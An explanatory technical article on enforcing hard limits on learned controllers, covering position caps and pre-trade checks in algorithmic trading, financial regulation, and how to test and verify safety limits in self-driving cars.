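*Idiosyncrasies and challenges of data driven learning in electronic trading* (Bacoyannis, Glukhov and colleagues, 2018) described J.P. Morgan's work on programs that carry out clients' orders. When a pension fund wants to sell a large holding, the broker's program splits the order into many small ones. Selling quickly pushes the price down, while selling slowly gives the market more time to move against the client. These programs traditionally contained tens of thousands of lines of hand-written code, which made a learned replacement attractive.

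The team distinguishes bad actions from prohibited ones. A bad action leads to a bad outcome, so an agent can learn from experience to avoid it. For example, selling too much at once lowers the price and the agent's reward. A prohibited action breaks a rule, which the agent "cannot learn from its environment and history", so people have to add the rule.

A position cap is a clear example of such a rule. If a fund's cap is 1,000 shares, the market will still fill an order for the 1,001st, so neither a simulator nor a record of past trades shows the cap. A crash has an obvious effect in any driving simulator, while crossing a lane line has one only if something is in the way. The position cap is therefore the hardest of the three limits to learn from experience alone, although it is the easiest to enforce.

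Bacoyannis and colleagues report that J.P. Morgan was running the second generation of its learned order-placement engine, which had a bounded action space. A single action can combine several orders with different prices, sizes and types, so the number of possible actions grows quickly. Bounding the space makes training manageable and rules out every action outside the bounds. The paper doesn't list the bounds, so it isn't clear whether any represented a client's or a regulator's limit.

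The engine also divided decisions into layers, because a program that reconsiders its orders every second makes 3,600 decisions an hour, too many for one policy to learn easily. The team trained separate policies for short tasks, such as placing an order that waits in the market or one that trades immediately, and then trained longer-term policies to combine them. Each layer has a defined job, which helps the bank explain the program's decisions where regulators require it.

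Layers can also cause a fund to exceed its position cap. If two lower policies may each buy up to 80 shares and the fund has room for only 100, both can stay within their own limits while together they exceed the cap, so something has to check their combined orders.

Bacoyannis and colleagues wanted a robust way to combine soft constraints with prohibited actions, because standard reinforcement learning maximises the average of a single number. They discuss one extension, which replaces the average with a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that a client would value as highly as the uncertain outcome:

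CE = U⁻¹(E[U(outcome)])

U is a utility function that gives large losses extra weight. Suppose an order gains 10 with probability 99% and loses 50 with probability 1%, and U(x) = −exp(−x/20). The average outcome is 9.4, but the certainty equivalent is 6.5. With −exp(−x/5), which weights large losses more heavily, the certainty equivalent falls to about −27, so the policy would send no order.

This helps with rare losses but not with prohibitions. If an order breaks the position cap and is certain to make money, any utility function that increases with money will score it higher than placing no order, so the cap has to be built into the system some other way.

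### Risk in the reward and limits on the action

Later advice to practitioners concentrates on the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a guide for investment managers, Halperin, Kolm and Ritter (2025) recommend including risk in the reward from the start, to avoid the pitfalls of "retrofitting risk controls". The research foundation of the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, published the guide. Halperin works at the asset manager Fidelity Investments, and Ritter is a partner at Ritter Alpha.

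One of their rewards is

δw − (κ/2) × (δw − μ)²

where δw is the change in wealth during a step, μ is an estimate of its average, and κ sets how strongly the policy should avoid risk. The second term penalises swings in either direction.

This reward limits the position only indirectly. If a policy forecasts that a share will gain m dollars, with a standard deviation of σ, its best holding is roughly m/(κσ²), ignoring trading costs. With m = 0.05, σ = 1 and κ = 0.0001, that is 500 shares. If m rises to 0.12, the best holding rises to 1,200 shares, above a 1,000-share cap. The policy is most likely to exceed the cap when its forecast is most optimistic, even if the forecast is wrong.

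The warning about retrofitting is still valid, because a policy trained without the cap may keep submitting orders for 1,200 shares and having them rejected. A car that learned to follow at 40 metres has similar trouble with a filter that requires 79. This is a reason to include the cap in training while keeping the check.

Halperin and colleagues' own example of selling 100,000 shares in an hour also contains a hard limit. At each step, the policy chooses how many shares to sell, between zero and the number remaining, so it can't sell more than the client ordered, whatever the reward.

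In September 2026, the trading firm Hudson River Trading described a project with a similar restriction in its *Intern Spotlight*. A long-term forecast sets a target position for each stock, and a learned policy uses short-term forecasts to decide when to trade towards it. Each day, the policy may buy or sell a given stock, but not both. If it also can't trade past the target, its holding stays between the starting position and the target. A program can then enforce a position cap by checking those two positions at the start of the day.

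The interns introduced the restriction to simplify the problem, not to control risk. They trained and tested the policies in a simulator based on historical market data, and the post doesn't mention limits for live trading. The learned policies made more money than a hand-written rule but sometimes fell short of the target. Falling short can't break an upper limit, but it would matter if the fund had to hold a minimum amount.

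One of the training algorithms also produced policies that made very different trades after small changes in the market. The interns suspected that the algorithm had fitted noise in the training data. Policies trained with proximal policy optimisation behaved more smoothly. An independent position check would work with either algorithm, because it depends on the order's size and not on how the policy produced it.

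These sources are a workshop paper, a guide and an intern project, and none reports how often a check blocked a learned policy's orders. Trading firms have little reason to publish such figures, since rivals could exploit a program if they knew where it had to stop buying. Carmakers have less choice, because US recall filings make some of their software failures public. The best public evidence on hard limits in trading comes from regulation and enforcement.

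### Two orders that each pass

A pre-trade check compares each order with the firm's limits before the order goes to the market. Suppose a fund has a cap of 1,000 shares and holds 900. Its policy sends two orders to buy 80 shares each, the second before the first has filled. If the check adds each order only to the current holding, it gets 980 both times and passes both. If both orders fill, the fund holds 1,060 shares.

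The check can prevent this by reserving room for every open purchase:

| Event | Held | Reserved | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 900 | 0 | 100 |
| The check accepts the first order for 80 | 900 | 80 | 20 |
| The check rejects the second order for 80 | 900 | 80 | 20 |
| 50 shares of the first order fill | 950 | 30 | 20 |
| The exchange confirms that it has cancelled the rest | 950 | 0 | 50 |

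The program must check the limit and reserve room for the order in a single operation. Otherwise, when the limit leaves room for only 100 shares, two 100-share orders that arrive at the same moment can both pass.

It must also wait for the exchange to confirm a cancellation before it releases the reserved room. Suppose it releases the room for the last 30 shares when it requests the cancellation, then accepts a new order for 50. If the 30 shares fill before the request reaches the exchange, and the new order also fills, the fund ends up with 1,030 shares.

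Reserving room means the fund buys fewer shares on average. Suppose each order has an independent 30% chance of filling completely and otherwise doesn't fill at all. Without reservations, the fund buys 48 shares on average but breaks its cap 9% of the time. If the check accepts the first order and cuts the second to 20 shares, the fund never breaks the cap but buys only 30 shares on average. Rejecting the second order outright reduces the average to 24.

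The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) considered this trade-off in its rule on order checks, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). It rejected a suggestion that brokers should count only completed trades, because a fast program can build up a large exposure before its orders fill. But because some strategies fill only a small share of their orders, the SEC lets brokers discount open orders according to their likelihood of filling, provided they keep checking the accuracy of the model behind the discount.

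With a 30% chance of filling, each 80-share order would count as 24 shares. The check would calculate a position of 948 and pass both orders, and the 9% risk of a breach would return. The real risk could be much higher, because orders to buy the same stock at similar prices tend to fill together when the price falls. If they always did, it would be 30%. A broker may accept this for a credit limit with some money in reserve, but a position cap that discounts orders can be breached, so it is no longer a hard limit.

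Splitting a limit across several exchanges can block orders that the total limit would allow. In the SEC's example, a customer has a total credit limit of $1 million and access to five trading venues. The broker may give each venue its own limit of $200,000, but it can't raise one venue's limit when another's is unused. The customer therefore can't place a $300,000 order on one exchange, even with no orders anywhere else. Splitting the fund's remaining room of 100 shares the same way would leave 20 per venue, and the first 80-share order would fail at every venue. A single shared check would allow it, but every order would then have to wait for that check.

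### Who controls the check

The US rule on these checks is Rule 15c3-5. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), it covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or similar trading system, for themselves or for customers. They need controls "reasonably designed" to reject:

- orders that would exceed a credit or capital threshold set in advance for each customer and for the broker itself, with separate thresholds by sector or security where appropriate
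- orders with an implausible price or size, and orders that look like duplicates.

The broker must keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control", with a narrow exception for some regulatory checks. The SEC reasoned that a customer in charge of the controls would in effect be policing itself. Brokers may use other companies' software only if those companies are independent of the customer.

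The same reasoning supports keeping a position check outside a learned policy. But as with a car's filter, separation helps less if the policy and the check use the same wrong data. If the fund holds 950 shares but its records show 900 because a trade report is missing, an order for 80 passes the check and takes the true holding over the limit, to 1,030. The check therefore needs position data that the firm regularly compares with its broker's or the exchange's records.

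SEC staff wrote in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that firms can't send an order that exceeds a limit and immediately cancel it, because the order might trade before the cancellation arrives. A broker may, however, raise a threshold after it has blocked an order, if it has good reasons and records them. The threshold is therefore a hard limit only for the trading program, and it offers little protection if the broker's staff approve every request to raise it.

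Rule 15c3-5 doesn't by itself enforce a fund's position cap. The broker sets thresholds to limit financial exposure, and they may be far above the fund's cap. According to the SEC's staff, only securities orders sent to exchanges and similar systems have to count towards the threshold, so a fund with 900 shares could add futures equivalent to another 200 without any of them counting. A fund with two brokers could also send an 80-share order through each, and neither broker would know about the other order. The fund needs its own check across all its brokers and products, with the brokers' checks as a backup.

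The European Union's main rules on this subject are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). Article 15 requires investment firms to have automatic price limits, a maximum value and size for orders, and a limit on the number of messages they send. The regulation's introduction also calls for real-time alerts when trading looks disorderly or breaches the firm's pre-trade limits, and for further controls after the trade.

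A maximum order size does not cap the total position. If each order is limited to 100 shares, a policy that starts with none can still breach a 1,000-share cap by buying 1,100 shares in 11 orders. Limiting it to one order per second would only give a person or another program a few seconds to react. Preventing the breach requires a check that adds open buy orders to the shares already held and compares the total with the cap.

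### A warning that a trader could override

A trader's error at Citigroup in May 2022 shows the difference between a warning and a block, though no learned policy was involved. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority described the case in 2024, when they fined the bank's London trading business a total of about £62 million.

A Citigroup trader wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but mistakenly created one worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which was set to sell it in small portions over the rest of the day. By the time the trader cancelled the order, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges, about 24 times the intended amount.

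A pop-up warned the trader, but the trader could override it without reading every alert. Citigroup had no hard block that would have rejected the whole basket.

Blocking individual orders isn't enough in such a case. If a firm limits each order to $1 billion, a mistaken basket of 300 orders could be worth $300 billion without breaking that limit. After an algorithm splits each order into smaller ones, they are even harder to distinguish from normal orders. The firm therefore has to check the basket's total value before releasing any of it, and keep a running total as the orders go out.

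Pop-up warnings are even less useful with a learned policy. The network doesn't take them as input, so the designer has to decide what happens when one appears. If the program confirms the warning automatically, it has no effect. If the program waits for a person to confirm it, the warning acts as a block that the person can lift.

Warnings still help the people who supervise a policy. The SEC suggests alerts when an account approaches its threshold. A fund with a cap of 1,000 shares could alert its staff at 950 and reject any order that could take its holding above 1,000. The alert gives staff time to find out why the policy is buying so much, and the cap holds even if nobody reads the alert.

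### A learned seller with a run-time check

In *Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits*, Borjigin and He (2025) combined penalties in training with a check at run time. Their policy has to sell 100,000 shares in one day on two simulated exchanges. Once a minute, it decides how many shares to offer on each exchange and the lowest price to accept. It may sell at most 10% of each exchange's volume in a minute and may not offer shares too far below the market price. It must also avoid trading with itself, a rule it always meets because it never buys.

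They formulate the task as a constrained Markov decision process but train with a fixed penalty proportional to the size of each violation, without a multiplier or budget. The run-time check then caps the proposed number of shares at 10% of the exchange's volume and raises any price below the minimum to that minimum. Because the limits on size and price are separate, this gives the nearest allowed action.

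Borjigin and He compared the policy with and without the check over 100 simulated days. They also tested three simple strategies: selling at an even pace, following the expected pattern of market volume, and selling everything immediately. The cost in the table is the shortfall from the starting price, in hundredths of a percent.

| Method | Cost | Highest share of volume in a minute | Reported violations per day |
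|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy with check | 2.15 | 9.8% | 0.0 |
| Learned policy without check | 2.05 | 15.3% | 1.7 |
| Following expected volume | 2.45 | 10.0% | 0.0 |
| Even pace | 2.80 | 10.0% | 0.0 |
| Immediate sale | 5.50 | about 100% | 0.0 |

Both learned policies were trained with penalties, but the one without the check still broke a limit 1.7 times a day. The check added 0.001% to the cost, or about $100 on a $10 million order, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The extra cost was about the same in a much thinner market.

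The reported violation counts may be unreliable. Immediate sale is listed with zero violations, but selling about 100% of a minute's volume must break a 10% cap, so the zero is either a mistake or based on a different definition.

When Borjigin and He switched the check off partway through a day, the policy soon tried to sell about 20% of a minute's trading volume. Despite the penalties in training, it had learned to profit from whatever trades it was allowed to make, so the limit held only while the check was on.

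Even with the check on, the policy can exceed the limit. Nobody knows a minute's total volume until the minute is over, so the check uses recent volume instead. Suppose 10,000 shares traded in the previous minute, and the check allows the policy to sell 1,000. If it sells all 1,000 and only 4,000 shares trade in the current minute, including its own, its share is 25%. The paper doesn't state whether the 9.8% in the results is a share of actual or estimated volume.

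Open orders cause the same problem as in the 1,000-share example. The simulator lets unfilled orders stay in the market, but the check, as described, limits only new volume. If 800 shares are left over from the previous minute and the policy offers another 1,000, both orders can fill in the same minute, and the policy would then have sold 18% of a total volume of 10,000. To prevent this, the check would have to subtract the leftover shares from the new allowance.

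Borjigin and He also want to prove to outsiders that the policy stayed within its limits. They propose a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that would show a list of trades satisfies the rules without revealing the trades. But they didn't generate any proofs and only ran the trading logs through a mock version of the process.

A real proof would also have to show that the list of actions is complete. The proof as described would establish only that the firm knows some list that satisfies the rules, and a list with no sales would satisfy them. A regulator could rely on the proof only if it were linked to the exchanges' own records.

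The volume limit can also conflict with the client's order. If only 900,000 shares trade during the day, the policy can sell at most 90,000 of its 100,000 shares. Borjigin and He didn't test this, but they suggest relaxing the limit or letting a person approve an exception. Either would let the policy finish the sale but give up the hard guarantee. A program that must keep the guarantee has to return the last 10,000 shares to the client unsold.

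## Testing whether the limit holds

A reviewer assessing the claim "this controller never violates the limit" may receive three kinds of evidence: a proof about the output construction or action filter, a proof about the neural network, or a count of violations in tests. Only a proof can support "never", and only if its assumptions hold. A test count can at best show that violations are rare.

| Evidence | What it assumes | What would refute it |
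|---|---|---|
| Proof about the output construction or filter | The model of the car or market is right, the inputs are correct, the code matches the proof, and nothing bypasses the check | An executed action outside the allowed set, or a measurement outside the assumed range |
| Proof about the network | The system stays in the range of states that the proof covers and moves as the model predicts | A state in that range from which the network's actions break the limit |
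| Count of violations in tests | The trials are independent, resemble real use and run the same software, and the testers notice every violation | A violation refutes "never", and a higher rate in use refutes the estimated bound |

An assumption can fail even if the proof contains no mistake, for example, when the car ahead brakes harder than a following-distance rule assumes. The reviewer should therefore ask for tests of the assumptions as well as the controller.

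### What zero violations can show

If each of n independent trials has a probability p of containing a violation, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the violation rate could still be as high as 1%.

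Some earlier experiments had no violations but were too small to rule out a low violation rate. Three versions of Safe Score Matching kept a simulated drone within its limits in all 500 test episodes, which bounds their violation rate at 0.6%. Borjigin and He reported no violations in 100 simulated trading days with their run-time check, which bounds the rate at 3% of days, or seven to eight trading days a year.

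The same formula works for time and distance. Showing that violations happen less than once in a billion hours would require about three billion hours of driving without one. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving day and night would take 34 years to reach that total.

Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. If one type of event never occurred in 200 million miles, the upper bound on its rate would be about 1.5 per 100 million miles. A single event would raise the bound to about 2.4, because the 3 in the formula would become 4.7. It would also disprove any claim that the event never happens.

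Counting failures works better for testing some of the assumptions behind a proof. For example, a filter may assume that the brakes respond within 0.2 seconds. If they do so in all of 1,000 independent test stops, we can be 95% confident that the chance of a longer delay is at most 0.3% per stop. This doesn't rule out a longer delay, but the testing takes days instead of decades.

### Why the real bound is often weaker

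Software changes reduce the number of trials that count. If the current version has driven only five million of the 200 million miles, those miles alone put an upper bound of 60 per 100 million miles on the rate. Older miles count only if the changes can't have affected the behaviour in question. Waymo's school-bus recall showed that this is hard to know.

Dependent trials have a similar effect. Suppose a developer reports 10,000 clean simulations but produced them by running 100 traffic scenes 100 times each, with slightly different starting speeds. If the outcome depends almost entirely on the scene, there are effectively only 100 trials, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%. Counting every 0.1-second step as a separate trial would be even more misleading.

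Choosing the best of several policies also invalidates the bound. If a developer trains 12 policies that each violate the limit in 0.5% of episodes, and tests each in 500 independent episodes, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show no violations. The developer should test the chosen policy again on new episodes. The developer should also do this after fixing a bug, since a policy that passes the scenes used to fix the bug may fail in others.

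Tests have to match the conditions in which people will use the system, because a million miles without a failure on dry motorways give little evidence of how it will perform on wet city streets. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) states that field tests must include relevant situations and weather as often as they occur in real use.

### Making rare failures frequent enough to count

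Simulation can avoid most of the three billion hours by starting shortly before a possible violation. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a method that takes a hazardous scene as given and simulates the car's reaction for a few seconds.

Suppose dangerous cut-ins happen once per 1,000 hours of driving, and a car gets through three million simulated cut-ins without a collision. The chance of a collision is then at most one in a million per cut-in, or one per billion hours of driving. At ten seconds each, the simulations take about 8,300 hours, while ordinary driving would take three billion hours, about 360,000 times as long, to include as many cut-ins.

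The bound depends on the assumed frequency of dangerous cut-ins. If they happen once every 100 hours, the bound is ten times higher. The simulated cut-ins also have to resemble real ones, including in the errors the car's sensors would make. The bound covers only cut-ins, so a complete estimate needs a similar calculation for every other way of breaking the limit.

Importance sampling, which can also make accidents more frequent in training, is useful when dangerous scenes are harder to separate from ordinary driving. Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues reported in Nature in 2023 that such a method sped up testing of an automated car by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. They trained the surrounding simulated cars to act dangerously at critical moments. They corrected for this with weights from a model of recorded human driving, so the estimate is only as accurate as that model.

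*Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns that importance sampling can fail when the simulated scenes don't cover the situations in which failures happen. One check is to try the method first on failures with a known probability. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, did this for more than 300 rare events in the outputs of generative models, some with a probability of one in a billion. They had an independent estimate for each event to compare against. They did not test driving systems.

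One realistic failure within the claimed operating conditions is enough to reject a claim that the limit is never broken, so the reviewer may not need a failure rate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) distinguishes estimating the probability of failure from falsification, which searches for individual failures. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two search methods to a commercial self-driving truck system and found rare failures where ordinary random simulation found none.

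### Testing the boundary and breaking the parts

Random driving rarely brings a car close to the point where the filter must change the car's decision, so testers should create these situations deliberately. They should also disable or delay parts of the system one at a time. The examples below use the car that travels at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry and needs 33.3 metres to stop, and the fund with a cap of 1,000 shares.

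| Test | Correct behaviour | Sign of failure in the log |
|---|---|---|
| The policy proposes holding speed with the lorry 35.4 metres ahead, then with it 35.2 metres ahead | The filter passes the proposal at 35.4 metres and brakes at 35.2 | The executed action matches the proposal at 35.2 metres |
| The distance reading freezes for half a second | The filter rejects the old reading and brakes | The recorded distance stays constant while the car moves |
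| The distance reading disappears | The filter brakes | The filter accepts a proposal although the distance field is empty or zero |
| The brakes respond 0.2 seconds late | The filter has allowed for the delay and started braking earlier | Braking begins two steps after the command, and the car stops closer to the lorry than predicted |
| Two orders for 100 shares arrive together when there is room for 100 | The check accepts one | Both accepted orders list 100 shares of available room |
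| The policy stops running | The car brakes in its lane, or the trading program sends no new orders | The last action repeats without a new proposal |
| The filter stops running | No proposal takes effect without a check | Every executed action matches its proposal, and the check results are missing |

These tests matter because the filter will keep accepting the same speed if its reading of the distance to the lorry stays frozen at 36 metres. After half a second the real distance is 26 metres, and even under full braking the vehicle would hit the lorry at about 9 metres per second.

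Testers should also start some tests beyond the boundary. With the lorry 33.2 metres ahead, the car can't avoid a collision, but it should still brake as hard as possible. Similarly, a fund may already hold 1,050 shares because of an earlier error. A check that accepts only orders leading to 1,000 shares or fewer would reject a sale of 30, which would leave 1,020, even though the sale brings the fund closer to the cap. The check should accept the sale and reject any purchase.

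Tests of simultaneous orders need many repetitions, because the error may appear only when two orders arrive within a few microseconds of each other. Testers can send thousands of pairs, vary the delay between the two orders slightly, and check that the shares held plus all open purchases never exceed 1,000.

A filter with a valid safety proof should work with any policy, so testers can replace the trained policy with one that always proposes the most dangerous action. This also tests the filter more often. If the filter changes 6.1% of the trained policy's actions, a million steps produce about 61,000 corrections. With the replacement policy, the filter has to correct the action at nearly every step near the boundary.

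Testers should run these tests before they count violations in ordinary use. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes a similar order, in which a system that fails a prescriptive test needs no further evaluation and only those that pass go on to a risk assessment.

### What to record

A reviewer can find the cause of a failure only if the system records enough at every step:

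- the raw proposal from the policy
- the filter's decision and the reason for it
- the executed action, measured at the brakes and steering or confirmed by the exchange
- the constraint function h, both as predicted and as measured afterwards
- the age of each input and the software version.

The log must record the executed action as measured, not as a copy of the command. If the program commands braking and the brakes don't respond, a copied value would make the log look normal. With a measured value, reviewers can distinguish a wrong decision from a command that the car failed to carry out.

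The value of h shows how close the system came to a violation. If the smallest distance to the lane line falls from 40 to 5 centimetres after an update, both versions have zero violations, but the newer one leaves far less room for error. Where possible, testers should calculate h from different data than the filter uses, because the same wrong reading could otherwise cause a violation and hide it. In a simulator, they can use the exact positions, and a fund can compare its own records with its broker's.

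The intervention rate, the share of proposals that the filter changes, can rise because traffic has changed or because a new policy relies more on the filter. A sudden drop from 6% to zero with the same policy and similar traffic suggests that the filter has stopped working. Testers can check this by sending the filter a proposal that it must reject.

The policy's average reward can't replace these records. *Lessons From RL Systems That Looked Fine Until They Didn't*, a talk by Ozoani, an investment firm's technology chief, covers finding violations that the total reward doesn't reveal.

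### Proving something about the network

A neural-network verifier takes a range for each input and calculates bounds on every output the network could produce. For example, suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where x is between −1 and 1, and its output must not exceed 1.5. ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each term can reach 1, so adding their maximums gives a bound of 2, which is too loose to show that the limit holds. If the verifier splits the range at x = 0, one term is always zero in each half, so the output is at most 1 and the limit holds.

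*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a leading verifier applies this idea. The verifier first searches for an input that breaks the limit. If it finds none, it calculates bounds for the whole range of inputs. Where the bounds are inconclusive, it splits the range into smaller pieces and processes tens of thousands of them at once. It returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown". It can also include a model of the car and check a barrier function's condition at every state in the range.

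An annual competition gives an idea of the sizes involved. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list these test problems among others:

| Problem | Network parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a simulated drone | 275 | 6 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
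| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 |
| Image classification | 138 million | 150,000 |

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, give the same sizes for the previous year. These are the sizes of the problems, and the tools may not have solved every case. The image network is much larger, but the tools only have to check whether small changes to a particular picture change its label, which involves no moving vehicle.

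For control, the number of inputs is often the greater obstacle. Splitting each of six inputs into ten parts gives a million combinations. A policy that receives two position and two speed values for each of 12 nearby vehicles has 48 inputs, so the same split would give 10⁴⁸ combinations. Verifiers avoid most of these splits, but they can't avoid the problem entirely. A cap on trading positions that is built into the policy's output can be proved without searching these combinations, because the proof doesn't depend on the network's weights.

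A "verified" result also depends on the tool and on rounding. One competitor, SobolBox, bases some of its positive answers on samples, and these are labeled "high-confidence but unsound" in its description. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues note that a result very close to the limit can change with the software that runs the network. A reviewer can ask for a proof with a small margin, such as h ≤ −0.001, and for a second verifier to confirm it.

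### From one action to a whole drive

A series of actions can make the car unsafe even if each one is within bounds. To check for this, a closed-loop verifier combines the network with a model of the car and calculates where the car could be after each step.

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition for such tools. One of its 12 problems is a car-following controller with five layers of 20 neurons. The model has six state variables, which are the position, speed and acceleration of each of two cars. The front car starts to slow at about 2 metres per second squared. The tool has to prove that, for the next five seconds, the gap stays above 10 metres plus the distance the rear car travels in 1.4 seconds. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers four tools applied to 12 closed-loop problems.

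A proof for the car-following problem would cover only starting speeds between 30 and 30.2 metres per second for the rear car and between 32 and 32.2 for the front car. Covering all speeds from 0 to 40 in ranges this narrow would take 200 ranges per car, or 40,000 combinations. After five seconds, the front car is still travelling at about 23 metres per second and slowing down, so the proof would not show that the rear car can stop safely.

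Proofs that cover longer periods are difficult because the calculated set of possible states is usually larger than the true one, and the excess can build up. If the excess widened the set by 1% at every 0.1-second step, the set would be 1.6 times its true width after five seconds and nearly 400 times after a minute. *Vancomycert* (2026) describes closed-loop verifiers as fundamentally limited to finite periods for this reason.

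*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can certify a controller as safe for an unlimited period if the calculated set of reachable states stops growing. If every state that could follow at the next step is already in the set, and the system has stayed safe up to that point, further steps can't lead to any new states. The method uses controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and choose one action for each, which makes the calculation easier.

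If the proof fails, the method works backwards from the possible violation and changes the actions in selected cells. Kresse and colleagues report successful repairs in cruise-control, docking and simple car tasks. Without a certificate, the safety claim remains unproven, but they point out that the controller isn't necessarily unsafe, because the violation may occur only in the excess part of the calculated set.

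### How Waymo accepts remaining risk

Before Waymo releases new software, it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which is a different question from whether a limit holds. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list 12 criteria for this decision, including cybersecurity, predicted collisions, compliance with traffic rules and monitoring after release. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says the company does this analysis before it deploys safety-relevant software updates or enters new areas.

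Most of these criteria don't require zero violations. Waymo compares its predicted collision rate with a benchmark based on human drivers. For traffic rules, it sets minimum test scores and, for the most important behaviours, target rates per mile or per encounter. It grades collision-avoidance tests by groups of scenarios, so a better result in one scenario can offset a worse result in another. This is useful for comparing a car with a human driver, but like an average cost, it can allow individual violations of a limit that must hold every time.

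When a requirement lacks a passed test, Waymo assesses the resulting risk rather than automatically stopping the release, and tracks any risk above "very low" until it is resolved. A single event can still block a release, and Favarò and colleagues write that this has happened.

The paper gives no numerical targets, so outsiders can't check whether a release meets them. Waymo also doesn't combine all the risks into one number, which Favarò and colleagues consider impossible at present. Senior staff weigh the results of all 12 criteria together, and a safety board makes the final decision. This approach is consistent with current regulation. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) reports that both UN Regulation 157 and the European Union's rules for automated driving define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline.

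Waymo can also approve a release with restrictions. It introduces new software gradually, limits the fleet's total mileage and decides how much each city gets. If 30 million miles without a violation put an upper bound of one per 10 million miles on the violation rate, a first stage of one million miles should produce at most 0.1 violations on average. The restrictions limit the harm from a mistaken estimate before Waymo notices the mistake, but a violation could still happen on the first day.
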